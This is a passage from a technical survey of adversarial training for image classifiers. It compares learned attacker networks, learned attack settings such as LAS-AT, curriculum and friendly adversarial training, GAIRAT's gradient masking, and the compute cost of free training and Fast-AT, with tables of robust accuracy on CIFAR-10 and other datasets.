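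The naive attacker also produces only one perturbation per image at a time. The classifier can lower its loss by learning to handle that perturbation while remaining vulnerable elsewhere in the ball. FGSM training fails similarly at larger ε, even though FGSM uses the gradient. The gradient attacker may avoid this failure because its rule for using the gradient keeps changing as the classifier adapts, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

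### The gain over PGD

Jiang and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 accuracies for PGD from Mądry and colleagues, who used a different training schedule, instead of training their own PGD classifier. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, because the two-step attacker's 7.3-point advantage could come from the schedule or other training details.

A later PGD result suggests that much of it does. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning the settings of PGD, also trained the same WRN-34-10 architecture with ordinary PGD, stopping early to avoid robust overfitting. This classifier matched the one trained with two-step L2L. It scored 55.08% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 54.32% for L2L, and its clean accuracy was 85.17%, compared with 85.35%.

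On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues did train their own PGD classifier. It scored 23.75% under 20-step PGD, while the gradient and two-step versions scored 28.67% and 31.03%. This experiment was fairer, but its baseline was also weak. The early-stopped PGD classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 scored 31.69%, with almost the same clean accuracy as the two-step version.

Early stopping might have improved the L2L classifiers too, so these comparisons across papers don't rule out a benefit from L2L. Under C&W on CIFAR-10, two-step L2L even scored higher than early-stopped PGD, at 57.07% against 53.91%. But C&W was stronger than 50-step PGD in the later tests and weaker than 20-step PGD in the L2L tests, so the two papers may have run it differently. A fair comparison would train both methods with the same schedule, choose checkpoints in the same way and run the same attacks.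 The saving in time is better supported, because Jiang and colleagues timed PGD and L2L themselves.

### Adversarial interpolation training

The most striking result in the L2L experiments is 80.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD. It comes from combining the gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu's method of changing both the image and its label.

The method pairs each training image with another random image. It perturbs the first image within the ball, with the similarity between the classifier's internal features for the two images as the attack objective. It also softens the label. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, the correct class keeps half of the label's weight, and the other half is spread evenly over every class except that of the second image. With ten classes and two images from different classes, the target probabilities are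 0.56 for the correct class, 0 for the second image's class and 0.06 for each of the others. The original method finds the perturbation with a single gradient step, while L2L uses the attacker network.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of the two versions classified correctly. For this comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, using the original method's code and the same architecture.

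| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 20 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.43 | 75.33 | 67.84 | 64.79 | 61.69 |
| With gradient attacker | 91.65 | 80.87 | 79.20 | 74.88 | 73.46 |

AutoAttack later showed that the base method was much less robust than its published results suggested. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their network, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. Attacking the cross-entropy alone left 71.40%, while APGD-T, which attacks a rescaled margin, left 37.54%. The adversarial examples still existed but were hard to find by following the gradient of the cross-entropy, a problem called gradient masking.

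AutoAttack's designers didn't test the L2L variant, and nobody seems to have published a retest since. The 36.45% is for a different network, so it is not an upper bound for this one. But the variant has the same softened labels and the same kind of attack objective, and Jiang and colleagues tested it only with PGD and C&W. Those attacks also left their copy of the base method with at least 61.69% accuracy, so they would probably have missed the same weakness in the variant. The best of the 25 non-random CIFAR-10 defences in AutoAttack's original test at 8/255 scored 59.53%. The variant's 80.87% is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and its ten-point gain over the base method may only mean that its adversarial examples are harder for PGD and C&W to find.

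Jiang and colleagues checked their other classifiers for gradient masking. When they tried 100,000 random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 test image, the two-step version kept an accuracy of 83.10%, far above its accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-100, PGD fooled the classifiers on every image once ε was large enough. One would expect both results if the gradients were useful to the attacker.

### A learned optimiser with 120 parameters

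An attacker network can also learn the rule for each attack step instead of the whole perturbation. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, first tested whether a better search would improve robustness. On MNIST, they set PGD's step size by line search, which tries a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Training with this search raised accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% against plain PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% against PGD with line search. But line search needs many extra loss calculations, so they trained a network to choose the steps.

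Their attacker is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. It handles every pixel value separately but with the same weights. At step t it receives the gradient gₜ for that value, and its memory hₜ is a list of ten numbers:

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(U gₜ + W hₜ)

δₜ = tanh(V hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + δₜ )

U and V have ten weights each and W has 100, for a total of 120. The network has none of the usual constant terms, because they would keep pushing the image away from a maximum after the search had reached it. The attacker's training objective is a weighted sum of the losses after each of the ten steps, with weights rising from 1 for the first step to 10 for the last, so raising the loss early also increases the objective.

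Xiong and Hsieh trained all the baselines themselves, using public code. TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, also needs an inner search, so they tried the learned optimiser there too. They included L2LDA, a 2019 method by Jang and colleagues in which a convolutional network with 500,944 parameters produces perturbations over several steps. The table gives clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, including 100-step PGD and C&W. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network with 16 layers.

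| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.17 / 94.28 | 81.11 / 40.75 | 86.28 / 45.13 |
| Learned optimiser | 99.20 / 95.51 | 81.22 / 42.89 | 85.92 / 45.98 |
| TRADES with PGD | 99.52 / 95.50 | 78.08 / 45.94 | 85.89 / 52.68 |
| TRADES with learned optimiser | 99.46 / 95.80 | 80.76 / 47.23 | 84.21 / 54.11 |
| L2LDA | 98.76 / 93.16 | 77.47 / 34.27 | 85.30 / 44.19 |

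The learned optimiser improved the lowest accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Nothing else changed, so this is better evidence for a learned attacker than the comparison with a copied baseline. But the gains are small, and Xiong and Hsieh ran each method five times and reported the lowest accuracy without the spread, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain is chance. On the Wide ResNet, TRADES gained 1.4 points in lowest accuracy but lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

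Training against the large convolutional attacker was less effective than training against PGD on every dataset and architecture, with a gap of 6.5 points on VGG-16. Xiong and Hsieh suggest that the attacker's many parameters make the minimax problem harder to optimise.

The PGD baseline on the Wide ResNet seems to have been weak here too. It scored 46.64% under ten-step PGD, while the early-stopped classifier from Jia and colleagues scored 56.07%. The networks may differ in size, but early stopping and other training choices probably matter much more than the 0.85 points gained from the learned optimiser. It is unknown whether the learned optimiser would still help an early-stopped classifier.

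The learned optimiser is a faster attack than PGD. Ten of its steps left the PGD-trained VGG-16 with 41.07% accuracy, compared with 42.32% after ten steps of PGD and 40.75% after a hundred. Accuracy kept falling beyond the ten steps the optimiser was trained for, to 40.70% after 40. But the optimiser maximises the cross-entropy, while C&W attacks the margin, and C&W was stronger against the TRADES-trained VGG-16, leaving 45.94% accuracy compared with the optimiser's 48.38%.

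### Learned noise for several types of attack

All these attackers work within the ℓ∞ ball, and robustness there may not extend to other kinds of change. An ℓ₁ limit restricts the sum of the changes to all pixels, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ₂ limit restricts the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) used a neural network to help a classifier resist all three types of attack.

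Their generator receives an image and some random numbers and outputs noise within the permitted range. It isn't an attacker in the usual sense, since its goal is to find noise that makes good training material. Each training step starts with a randomly chosen attack type, for which PGD produces adversarial examples. Three updates follow:

1. A temporary copy of the classifier takes one training step on the noisy images.
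2. The generator changes its weights so that this temporary copy would have a lower loss on the adversarial examples.
3. The real classifier trains on the adversarial examples, with an extra penalty if its predictions differ between the clean, adversarial and noisy versions of an image.

In the second update, the generator learns to produce more of the kinds of noise that make the classifier better at resisting real attacks when it trains on them. The fixed attack therefore stays in the training loop, and the generator supplements it.

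The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer wide residual network. "All three" is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack of every type, and the average is over the three types. Multiple steepest descent, an earlier method by Maini and colleagues, considers all three types at each step of a single attack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | All three | Average | Hours |
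|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 25.6 | 41.9 | 4.5 |
| Worst of the three types | 84.2 | 39.7 | 54.1 | 16.3 |
| Multiple steepest descent | 82.7 | 42.7 | 53.6 | 16.7 |
| One random type per batch | 86.6 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 5.5 |
| Random type, penalty, random noise | 80.3 | 40.6 | 55.4 | 6.8 |
| Random type, penalty, learned noise | 81.7 | 41.4 | 57.2 | 8.4 |

The last two rows isolate the generator's effect. Replacing random noise with learned noise added 0.8 points to the share of images that survive all three attack types. The standard deviation of the final figure over three runs was 0.7 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The penalty for inconsistent predictions, together with random noise, had already added 5.6 points. The generator had a clearer effect on the average, adding 1.8 points, mostly from ℓ₁ attacks.

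On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, learned noise raised the share of images classified correctly under all three attack types from 31.1% to 34.2%, and the average accuracy across the three from 53.5% to 57.4%. These gains are larger, although the first two figures had standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.0 points.

The full method took about half as long as the other methods that train on several types, but it didn't always produce the most robust classifier. Multiple steepest descent did 1.3 points better against all three types on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training on the worst type scored 29.8% and training with the learned noise scored 28.1%. These figures matter more for security than the average, because an attacker who can choose among the types can use the one the classifier resists least.

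Madaan and colleagues included AutoAttack in their ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ tests, which makes those figures more reliable than the ones for L2L. Their ℓ₁ tests used three other attacks. They also tried spatial attacks, which were not used in training. On SVHN the learned-noise classifier scored 65.0% and the best competing method 58.7%, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 52.4% and the best competitor 54.3%. The learned noise therefore doesn't reliably protect against new kinds of attack.

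### Attacker networks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work still develops attacker networks but often trains them separately from the classifier. *The Power of Many* (2025) first trains a convolutional generator against a classifier whose weights are reset at random at the start of every epoch and otherwise stay fixed. The generator therefore has to learn patterns that work against many classifiers. Its weights are then frozen, and it serves as an extra image transformation in robust training.

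Keeping the generator fixed avoids the computation and possible instability of updating two networks together. But a fixed generator always produces the same perturbation for a given image. If training used no other perturbations, the classifier could learn to handle that one and remain vulnerable to others, as happened with the naive attacker in L2L. The method's success therefore depends on what else the training includes.

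The attacker in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) receives an image and its label and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a perturbation for each pixel. The main model then trains on random samples from this distribution, which adds variety because the same image can appear with many different perturbations. The image version uses MNIST, on which even the early GAN-based defences did fairly well against simple attacks, so the results provide little evidence about harder images.

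Other recent attackers leave the classifier fixed. *GENADA* (2026) trains a generator to attack classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. The attack applies the generator several times, adding a small perturbation each time. The paper's theoretical analysis relates how far the attack falls short of the best one to the generator's inability to represent the best perturbation and the error left after training. These limits would also apply to an attacker used in adversarial training, where the best perturbation changes whenever the classifier does. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) describes a GAN-based attacker that learns from a frozen classifier, which identifies people from the positions of their joints.

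Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have so far supported robust training without acting as the attacker. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to supply synthetic training images and useful internal features, and reports that this improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Diffusion-based attackers do exist, such as *VENOM* (2025), which generates adversarial images from text without restricting them to a small ball around an existing photograph. Training on such images would address a different perturbation set, and any gain in robustness to that set would not show up as higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

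Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, is also rarely used to train attackers for image classifiers. Jia and colleagues used it for the attacker in 2022, but only to choose the settings for PGD. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies it to the classifier instead. The paper also cites a text-classification method that trains a generator and a classifier together in a similar way, which improved resistance to word substitutions.

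## Training experiments that learn the settings of the attack

A developer can vary PGD's settings during training instead of replacing PGD with an attacker network. Researchers first did this with hand-written rules, most of which trained the classifier on weak attacks before strong ones. A later method, LAS-AT, trains a network to choose the settings for each image.

### Hand-made schedules

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) measures the difficulty of an attack by its number of PGD steps. Training starts on unaltered images, then moves to one-step PGD and adds steps one at a time, up to seven on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, the algorithm measures the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly under every attack up to the current number of steps. If that share hasn't risen for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the best version of the network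 and adds a step.

During the harder lessons, the network lost robustness to weaker attacks. On SVHN, one network resisted six-step PGD on almost every image after the seven-step lesson, but on fewer than 10% during the nine-step lesson. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed examples from all earlier lessons into each batch. They also rounded every colour value to one of 16 levels (4-bit quantisation) before passing the image to the network.

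With both additions, a ResNet-50 classified 65.93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under all of Cai and colleagues' attacks, compared with 45.39% after ordinary PGD training. But the curriculum alone scored 41.09%, and the curriculum with mixed batches only 2.85%. The gain appeared only with rounding, which is suspicious because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so can mask gradients. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers easily broke rounding as a defence on its own, but argue that it leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from. At ε = 8/255, however, a typical colour value can still be rounded to either of two levels, which leaves roughly 2³⁰⁷² possible images.

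More steps don't always make a stronger attack, because PGD can overshoot, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected. Their method, DART (dynamic adversarial training), instead measures how close PGD has come to a maximum. If δ is the current perturbation and g the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, the measure is

c = ε · ‖g‖₁ − δ · g

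where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear. For example, with ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05), the first term is 0.4 and the second 0.25, so c is 0.15. Moving the second pixel to −0.1 brings c down to 0.

DART stops PGD on each image when c falls to a threshold, or after ten steps. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5, falls linearly to zero by epoch 100, and stays there for the last 20 epochs. A small c doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because c is also zero wherever the loss is flat, as in the earlier example where PGD could not leave its starting point. A simpler experiment better supports starting with weak attacks. Wang and colleagues replaced the first 20 epochs of PGD training with FGSM and obtained a more robust network.

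*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT), which needs no schedule. FAT stops PGD as soon as the classifier mislabels the image, or a fixed number of steps later, usually one to three. If the classifier first mislabels an image after the fourth of ten steps and the developer allows one extra step, training uses the image produced by the fifth. If the classifier keeps labelling the image correctly, PGD runs for all ten steps.

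Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks push images deep into the region of another class, which makes it hard to fit both classes at once. As the classifier becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training examples automatically become harder. Stopping PGD early also saves computation. But *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that FAT, like the curriculum, has no quantitative measure of attack strength.

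The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that wide residual networks trained with each method classify correctly at a test ε of 8/255. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who took the PGD figures from Mądry and colleagues. The FAT rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed settings | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
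| Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| DART | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| FAT, training ε = 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| FAT, training ε = 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

The curriculum had almost no effect under PGD and lost 4.5 points under C&W. DART gained 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under C&W. At the usual training ε, FAT mainly improved clean accuracy, and a later test by Jia and colleagues suggests that it reduces robustness. In that test, a FAT network scored 47.48% under AutoAttack, while a network trained with PGD and early stopping scored 51.69%.

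### How LAS-AT chooses an attack

LAS-AT ("learnable attack strategy") is the method of Jia and colleagues, whose PGD baseline served above as a check on L2L. It trains two networks. One is the classifier. The other, the strategy network, is a ResNet-18 that receives a training image and outputs a probability for each option of three PGD settings:

- a maximum perturbation from 3 to 15, in units of 1/255
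- a step size from 1 to 6, in the same units
- a number of steps from 3 to 15

If every whole number in these ranges is an option, there are 1,014 combinations. The algorithm samples one using the network's probabilities, runs PGD with it against the current classifier, and trains the classifier on the result. Two copies of the same image can therefore receive different attacks, and the probabilities change during training.

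To judge a strategy, the algorithm also makes a trial update. It takes one training step on the adversarial example, which turns the classifier's parameters θ into θ′, and then tests the updated classifier twice. One test uses the clean image x. The other uses x_ref, an adversarial example from a fixed reference attack, such as ten steps of PGD with step size 2 and ε = 8/255. With x_adv for the example that the chosen strategy produced, the strategy's score is

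L(θ, x_adv, y) − 2 · L(θ′, x_ref, y) − 4 · L(θ′, x, y)

The strategy network learns to raise this score. Only the first term puts it in conflict with the classifier, which learns to lower the same loss. The other two terms are higher when the classifier has a lower loss after the trial update, on the reference attack and on the clean image. The strategy network therefore partly works against the classifier and partly helps train it, much like the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues, which also learned from a trial update.

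Because the teaching terms have weights of 2 and 4, small increases in their losses can cancel a larger increase in the first loss. Suppose a harsher strategy raises the first loss from 2.0 to 2.6, but the updated classifier's losses on the reference attack and the clean image are each 0.1 higher. The score gains 0.6 from the first term and loses 0.2 and 0.4 from the others, so it does not change. In practice, a single update changes a classifier only slightly, so the last two terms may differ little between strategies.

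### Learning from sampled settings

Ordinary backpropagation can train the classifier but not the strategy network. The number of attack steps is an integer, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Sampling the attack's settings from the network's output also blocks the gradient.

Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning that needs only the score of each strategy tried. With φ for the strategy network's parameters and p(a | x, φ) for the probability that it gives to strategy a, the update direction is the average over the batch of

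score · ∇φ log p(a | x, φ)

Strategies with high scores thus become more likely relative to those with low scores. For example, suppose there are only two options, ε = 4 and ε = 12, with scores of 1 and 3, and the probability of choosing 12 is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a single parameter z. At z = 0, both options have probability 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 when the draw is 12 and −0.5 when it is 4. Multiplying by the score gives 1.5 or −0.5, each half the time, so the average is 0.5. This is exactly the derivative of the expected score, and computing it does not require differentiating through the attack. However, an estimate from a single draw is noisy, since both 1.5 and −0.5 are far from the average.

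Training the strategy network also takes extra time, because each of its updates needs a trial step and a second attack. A setting k controls how often these updates happen. Jia and colleagues write that the classifier updates once for every k updates of the strategy network, but their timings fit only the reverse, one strategy update for every k classifier updates, since training gets faster as k increases. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training took 261 minutes. LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes at k = 1. At k = 40, the value they chose, it took 365 minutes, 40% more than PGD.

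Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.15% for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 and between 53.53% and 54.29% for the five values of k. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with k, and much of the 0.76-point range may be chance. The highest accuracy, at k = 40, was only 1.14 points above that of PGD training.

The method comes with a convergence theorem, but the theorem assumes that the score is strongly concave in the strategy network's parameters, which implies a single peak. Deep networks don't generally satisfy this condition, so the theorem gives little indication of whether the training runs converge.

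### Results under AutoAttack

The strategy network can also supply the attack settings for other training methods. Jia and colleagues combined it with PGD training, with TRADES, and with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the classifier against small harmful changes to its own weights as well as to the images. The table shows the results for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with the figure for the base method first in each cell and the figure for the version with learned settings second.

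| Base method | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, early-stopped | 85.17 / 86.23 | 54.88 / 56.12 | 51.69 / 53.58 |
| TRADES | 85.72 / 85.24 | 55.90 / 56.80 | 53.40 / 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 / 87.74 | 57.92 / 59.79 | 53.90 / 55.52 |

The gains under AutoAttack are 1.9, 0.8 and 1.6 points, about as large as those under PGD, so there is no sign that the learned settings only make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the same three combinations gained between 1.1 and 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose in eight of the nine comparisons. Jia and colleagues report one figure per network, with no spread over repeated runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gains under AutoAttack in all nine comparisons.

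The result on a much larger network, WRN-70-16, is less informative. LAS-AT with AWP scored 57.61% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.20% for an earlier method by Gowal and colleagues. The gap is 41 of the 10,000 test images, and the two methods differ in more than the attack settings.

The comparison with hand-made schedules probably greatly overstates LAS-AT's advantage. With FAT's training setup, LAS-AT scored 55.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.80% for fixed PGD and 49.86% for FAT. But the fixed PGD figure comes from the original network by Mądry and colleagues, as it did for L2L. The early-stopped PGD baseline of Jia and colleagues scored 55.08%, about half a point less than LAS-AT.

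An ablation on ResNet-18 tests the three parts of the score separately. The figures are again percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

| Terms in the score | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
| With the reference-attack term | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| With the clean-image term | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
| All three | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

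Under ten-step PGD, the full method gains 1.14 points over PGD training, of which the purely adversarial version accounts for 0.73. Under AutoAttack, the two teaching terms add 0.28 and 0.14 points when used separately and 0.83 when used together. These differences are about as large as the unexplained variation across values of k, so it is uncertain how much the teaching terms contribute.

### Training above the test ε

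At the start of training, the strategy network chooses values for the maximum perturbation, ε, from across the whole range of 3 to 15. Late in training, it mostly chooses a few large values. The tests allow perturbations of at most 8, so much of the late training probably allows larger perturbations than the tests do. This shift is unsurprising, because a larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation and so permits at least as high a loss. The network may therefore have mainly learned to increase ε, which a developer could do by hand.

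The FAT experiments show that a larger training ε can help by itself. When Zhang and colleagues doubled it from 8/255 to 16/255 while still testing at 8/255, accuracy rose by 3.7 points under 20-step PGD and by 1.8 under C&W. Both gains are comparable to those from LAS-AT. Ordinary PGD training benefits less from a larger ε. In their tests on ResNet-18, its robust accuracy rose slightly as the training ε increased, then dropped sharply, and training effectively failed above 0.06, or about 15/255. The range of ε available to LAS-AT ends just below that point. Zhang and colleagues had also suggested increasing ε over the course of training.

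Clean accuracy is the best evidence that the larger ε doesn't fully explain LAS-AT's results. Doubling ε lowered FAT's clean accuracy by 2.3 points, whereas LAS-AT usually improved clean accuracy. The difference might come from mixing small and large perturbations early in training, or from choosing a suitable attack for each image. The drift in ε alone also doesn't show how strong the attacks became, because ε only limits the perturbation. For example, three steps of size 1 from the clean image move a pixel by at most 3, even if the limit is 15.

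Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with random search and two automatic methods for choosing settings, all with the same ranges, and LAS-AT was the most robust under every attack. Access to large values of ε is therefore not enough to match it. But their main comparisons don't include PGD training with a fixed ε, such as 12/255, or with a simple increase in ε from 3/255 to 15/255. Another useful control would draw settings from the strategy network's overall distribution at each stage, regardless of the image. If that did equally well, the benefit would come from the schedule rather than from fitting the attack to each image.

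### Other adaptive methods and the failure of GAIRAT

After LAS-AT, *A2* (2022) proposed an automated attacker that tunes the perturbation for each example during training. The motivation was that every extra PGD step slows training, while Wong and colleagues had found that a well-tuned one-step attack could give robustness comparable to that from many steps. A 2024 method by Lin and Liao, described in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), instead strengthens the attack by building each epoch's adversarial examples on those from earlier epochs, which spreads a long search over the whole of training.

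Training can also adapt to each image without changing the attack. The method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, counts κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands before the classifier mislabels it. Images that fail early are presumably close to the boundary between classes, so they receive more weight in the training loss. With K steps in total, the weight before normalisation is

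(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ is a constant. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that lasts for seven has a weight of 0.02. The rationale is that a network has limited capacity and should spend it on the vulnerable images.

GAIRAT scored higher than standard adversarial training under PGD but lower under AutoAttack. In the original tests, its best checkpoint scored 57.81% under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. It still led by 4.3 points under a tougher version of PGD with 40 steps and five random starts. In later tests by Jia and colleagues, GAIRAT scored 59.54% under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.08% for early-stopped PGD training. Under AutoAttack, it scored only 40.30%, 11.4 points below the PGD-trained network.

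A very small change to PGD exposes much of GAIRAT's weakness. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's logits (its raw class scores) by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. This leaves every prediction the same but changes the gradient that PGD follows. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from the reported 53.76% for its last checkpoint to 43.89%. For a network from standard adversarial training, the same scaling weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps had barely affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed the problem.

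Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients. Scaling probably also helps PGD concentrate on one wrong class. If two wrong classes have logits of 0.3 and 0.1, the cross-entropy gives the first only 1.2 times as much influence on the gradient as the second, so PGD moves the input towards both. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the ratio to 7.4, and PGD then moves the input mainly towards the first. Margin attacks also concentrate on one wrong class, which would explain why C&W, without any scaling, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 45.57% in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

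GAIRAT's developers concede that it defends well against PGD but not equally well against all attacks. A version trained with additional data scored 59% under AutoAttack, so reweighting does not always fail this badly. But testing with more steps or more random starts had not revealed the collapse. The original tests of DART and FAT used FGSM, PGD and C&W, and under AutoAttack FAT also did worse than ordinary early-stopped training.

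## What robustness costs in compute and accuracy

Much of the interest in learned attackers comes from the hope of avoiding PGD's slow search for each image. A convenient unit of compute is the forward-backward pass, in which the network processes a batch and backpropagation computes the gradients. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that training against K-step PGD takes about K + 1 times as much compute, because it needs K passes to build the attack and one more to update the weights.

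This slightly overstates the compute required, because an attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count compute in forward passes instead. A full backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary update is equivalent to three. A PGD step is equivalent to two, because its backward pass skips the weight gradients. Ten PGD steps are therefore equivalent to 20, and the extra passes for the TRADES loss bring the total to 27, nine times the compute of an ordinary update.

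Counting passes through the classifier can understate training time when the attacker is itself a network. The gradient attacker in L2L needs only two such passes per batch, but Jiang and colleagues found that training took almost six times as long as for an ordinary classifier, because the attacker also has to be run and trained.

### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra cost by using each pass twice. Backpropagation through the network can compute the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together. "Free" training uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the perturbation:

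δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L), −ε, ε )

One such update is only a single-step attack, so the algorithm trains on each batch m times in a row, strengthening the perturbation each time. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates constant. The final perturbation for one batch becomes the starting perturbation for the next, even though the images differ.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a Wide ResNet classifies correctly at ε = 8/255. The PGD-trained network is the one Mądry and colleagues released.

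| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matches the PGD-trained network in about a seventh of the time. But the PGD baseline again lacks early stopping, so the comparison overstates the free method's advantage. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network in two days on four graphics processors (GPUs) that kept 40% accuracy under PGD. An earlier project by Xie and colleagues had used 128 GPUs.

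Free adversarial training matches the compute of ordinary training only when the ordinary run is equally long. *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong, Rice and Kolter, points out that the method still needs more than 200 epochs and ten hours for CIFAR-10, while ordinary training can finish in minutes.

### Fast-AT and catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter's alternative, Fast-AT, goes back to a single attack step. It starts from a random point z in the ball, takes one step of size α = 1.25ε and projects the result back:

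δ = Π( z + α · sign(g) ), where g = ∇δ L(θ, x + z, y)

This method takes two passes per batch. It differs from FGSM only in its random start and longer step, but the random start makes the size of the perturbation vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose ε is 8 levels out of 255 and the step is 10. If a pixel has a positive gradient and its perturbation starts at 0, the step moves it to 10 and the projection brings it back to 8. If the perturbation starts at −6, it ends at 4. On average, 37.5% of the pixels end short of the limit.

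Single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses abruptly while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Robey and colleagues report a clear example, although they don't use the term. Their FGSM-trained network scored 42.64% under ten-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 1.49% at its last. It scored 94% under FGSM at both checkpoints, well above its accuracy on clean images, so it had probably learned to recognise the pattern that FGSM adds. By comparison, their PGD-trained network lost about seven points to robust overfitting.

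A one-pixel example shows how the collapse can happen. Suppose the loss at perturbation δ is 8t(1 − t), where t = δ/ε. The loss is zero at the clean image and at the full perturbation, but it reaches 2 halfway between them. FGSM steps straight to t = 1, where the loss is zero, so it misses the peak that PGD finds with smaller steps. A network trained only on FGSM examples can lower its training loss by learning a loss surface with this shape.

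Because of the bend, the gradients at t = 0 and t = 1 point in opposite directions. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy based on gradient alignment, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and −1 between the gradients at the two ends of the example. Catastrophic overfitting always comes with a sharp fall in alignment, so the remedy adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. The penalty requires differentiating through gradients, which makes training more than three times slower than Fast-AT.

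N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses less compute. It adds stronger random noise to the image, takes the usual single step from there and skips the projection, so the perturbation may exceed ε. The method needs no more passes than Fast-AT.

### How Fast-BAT works

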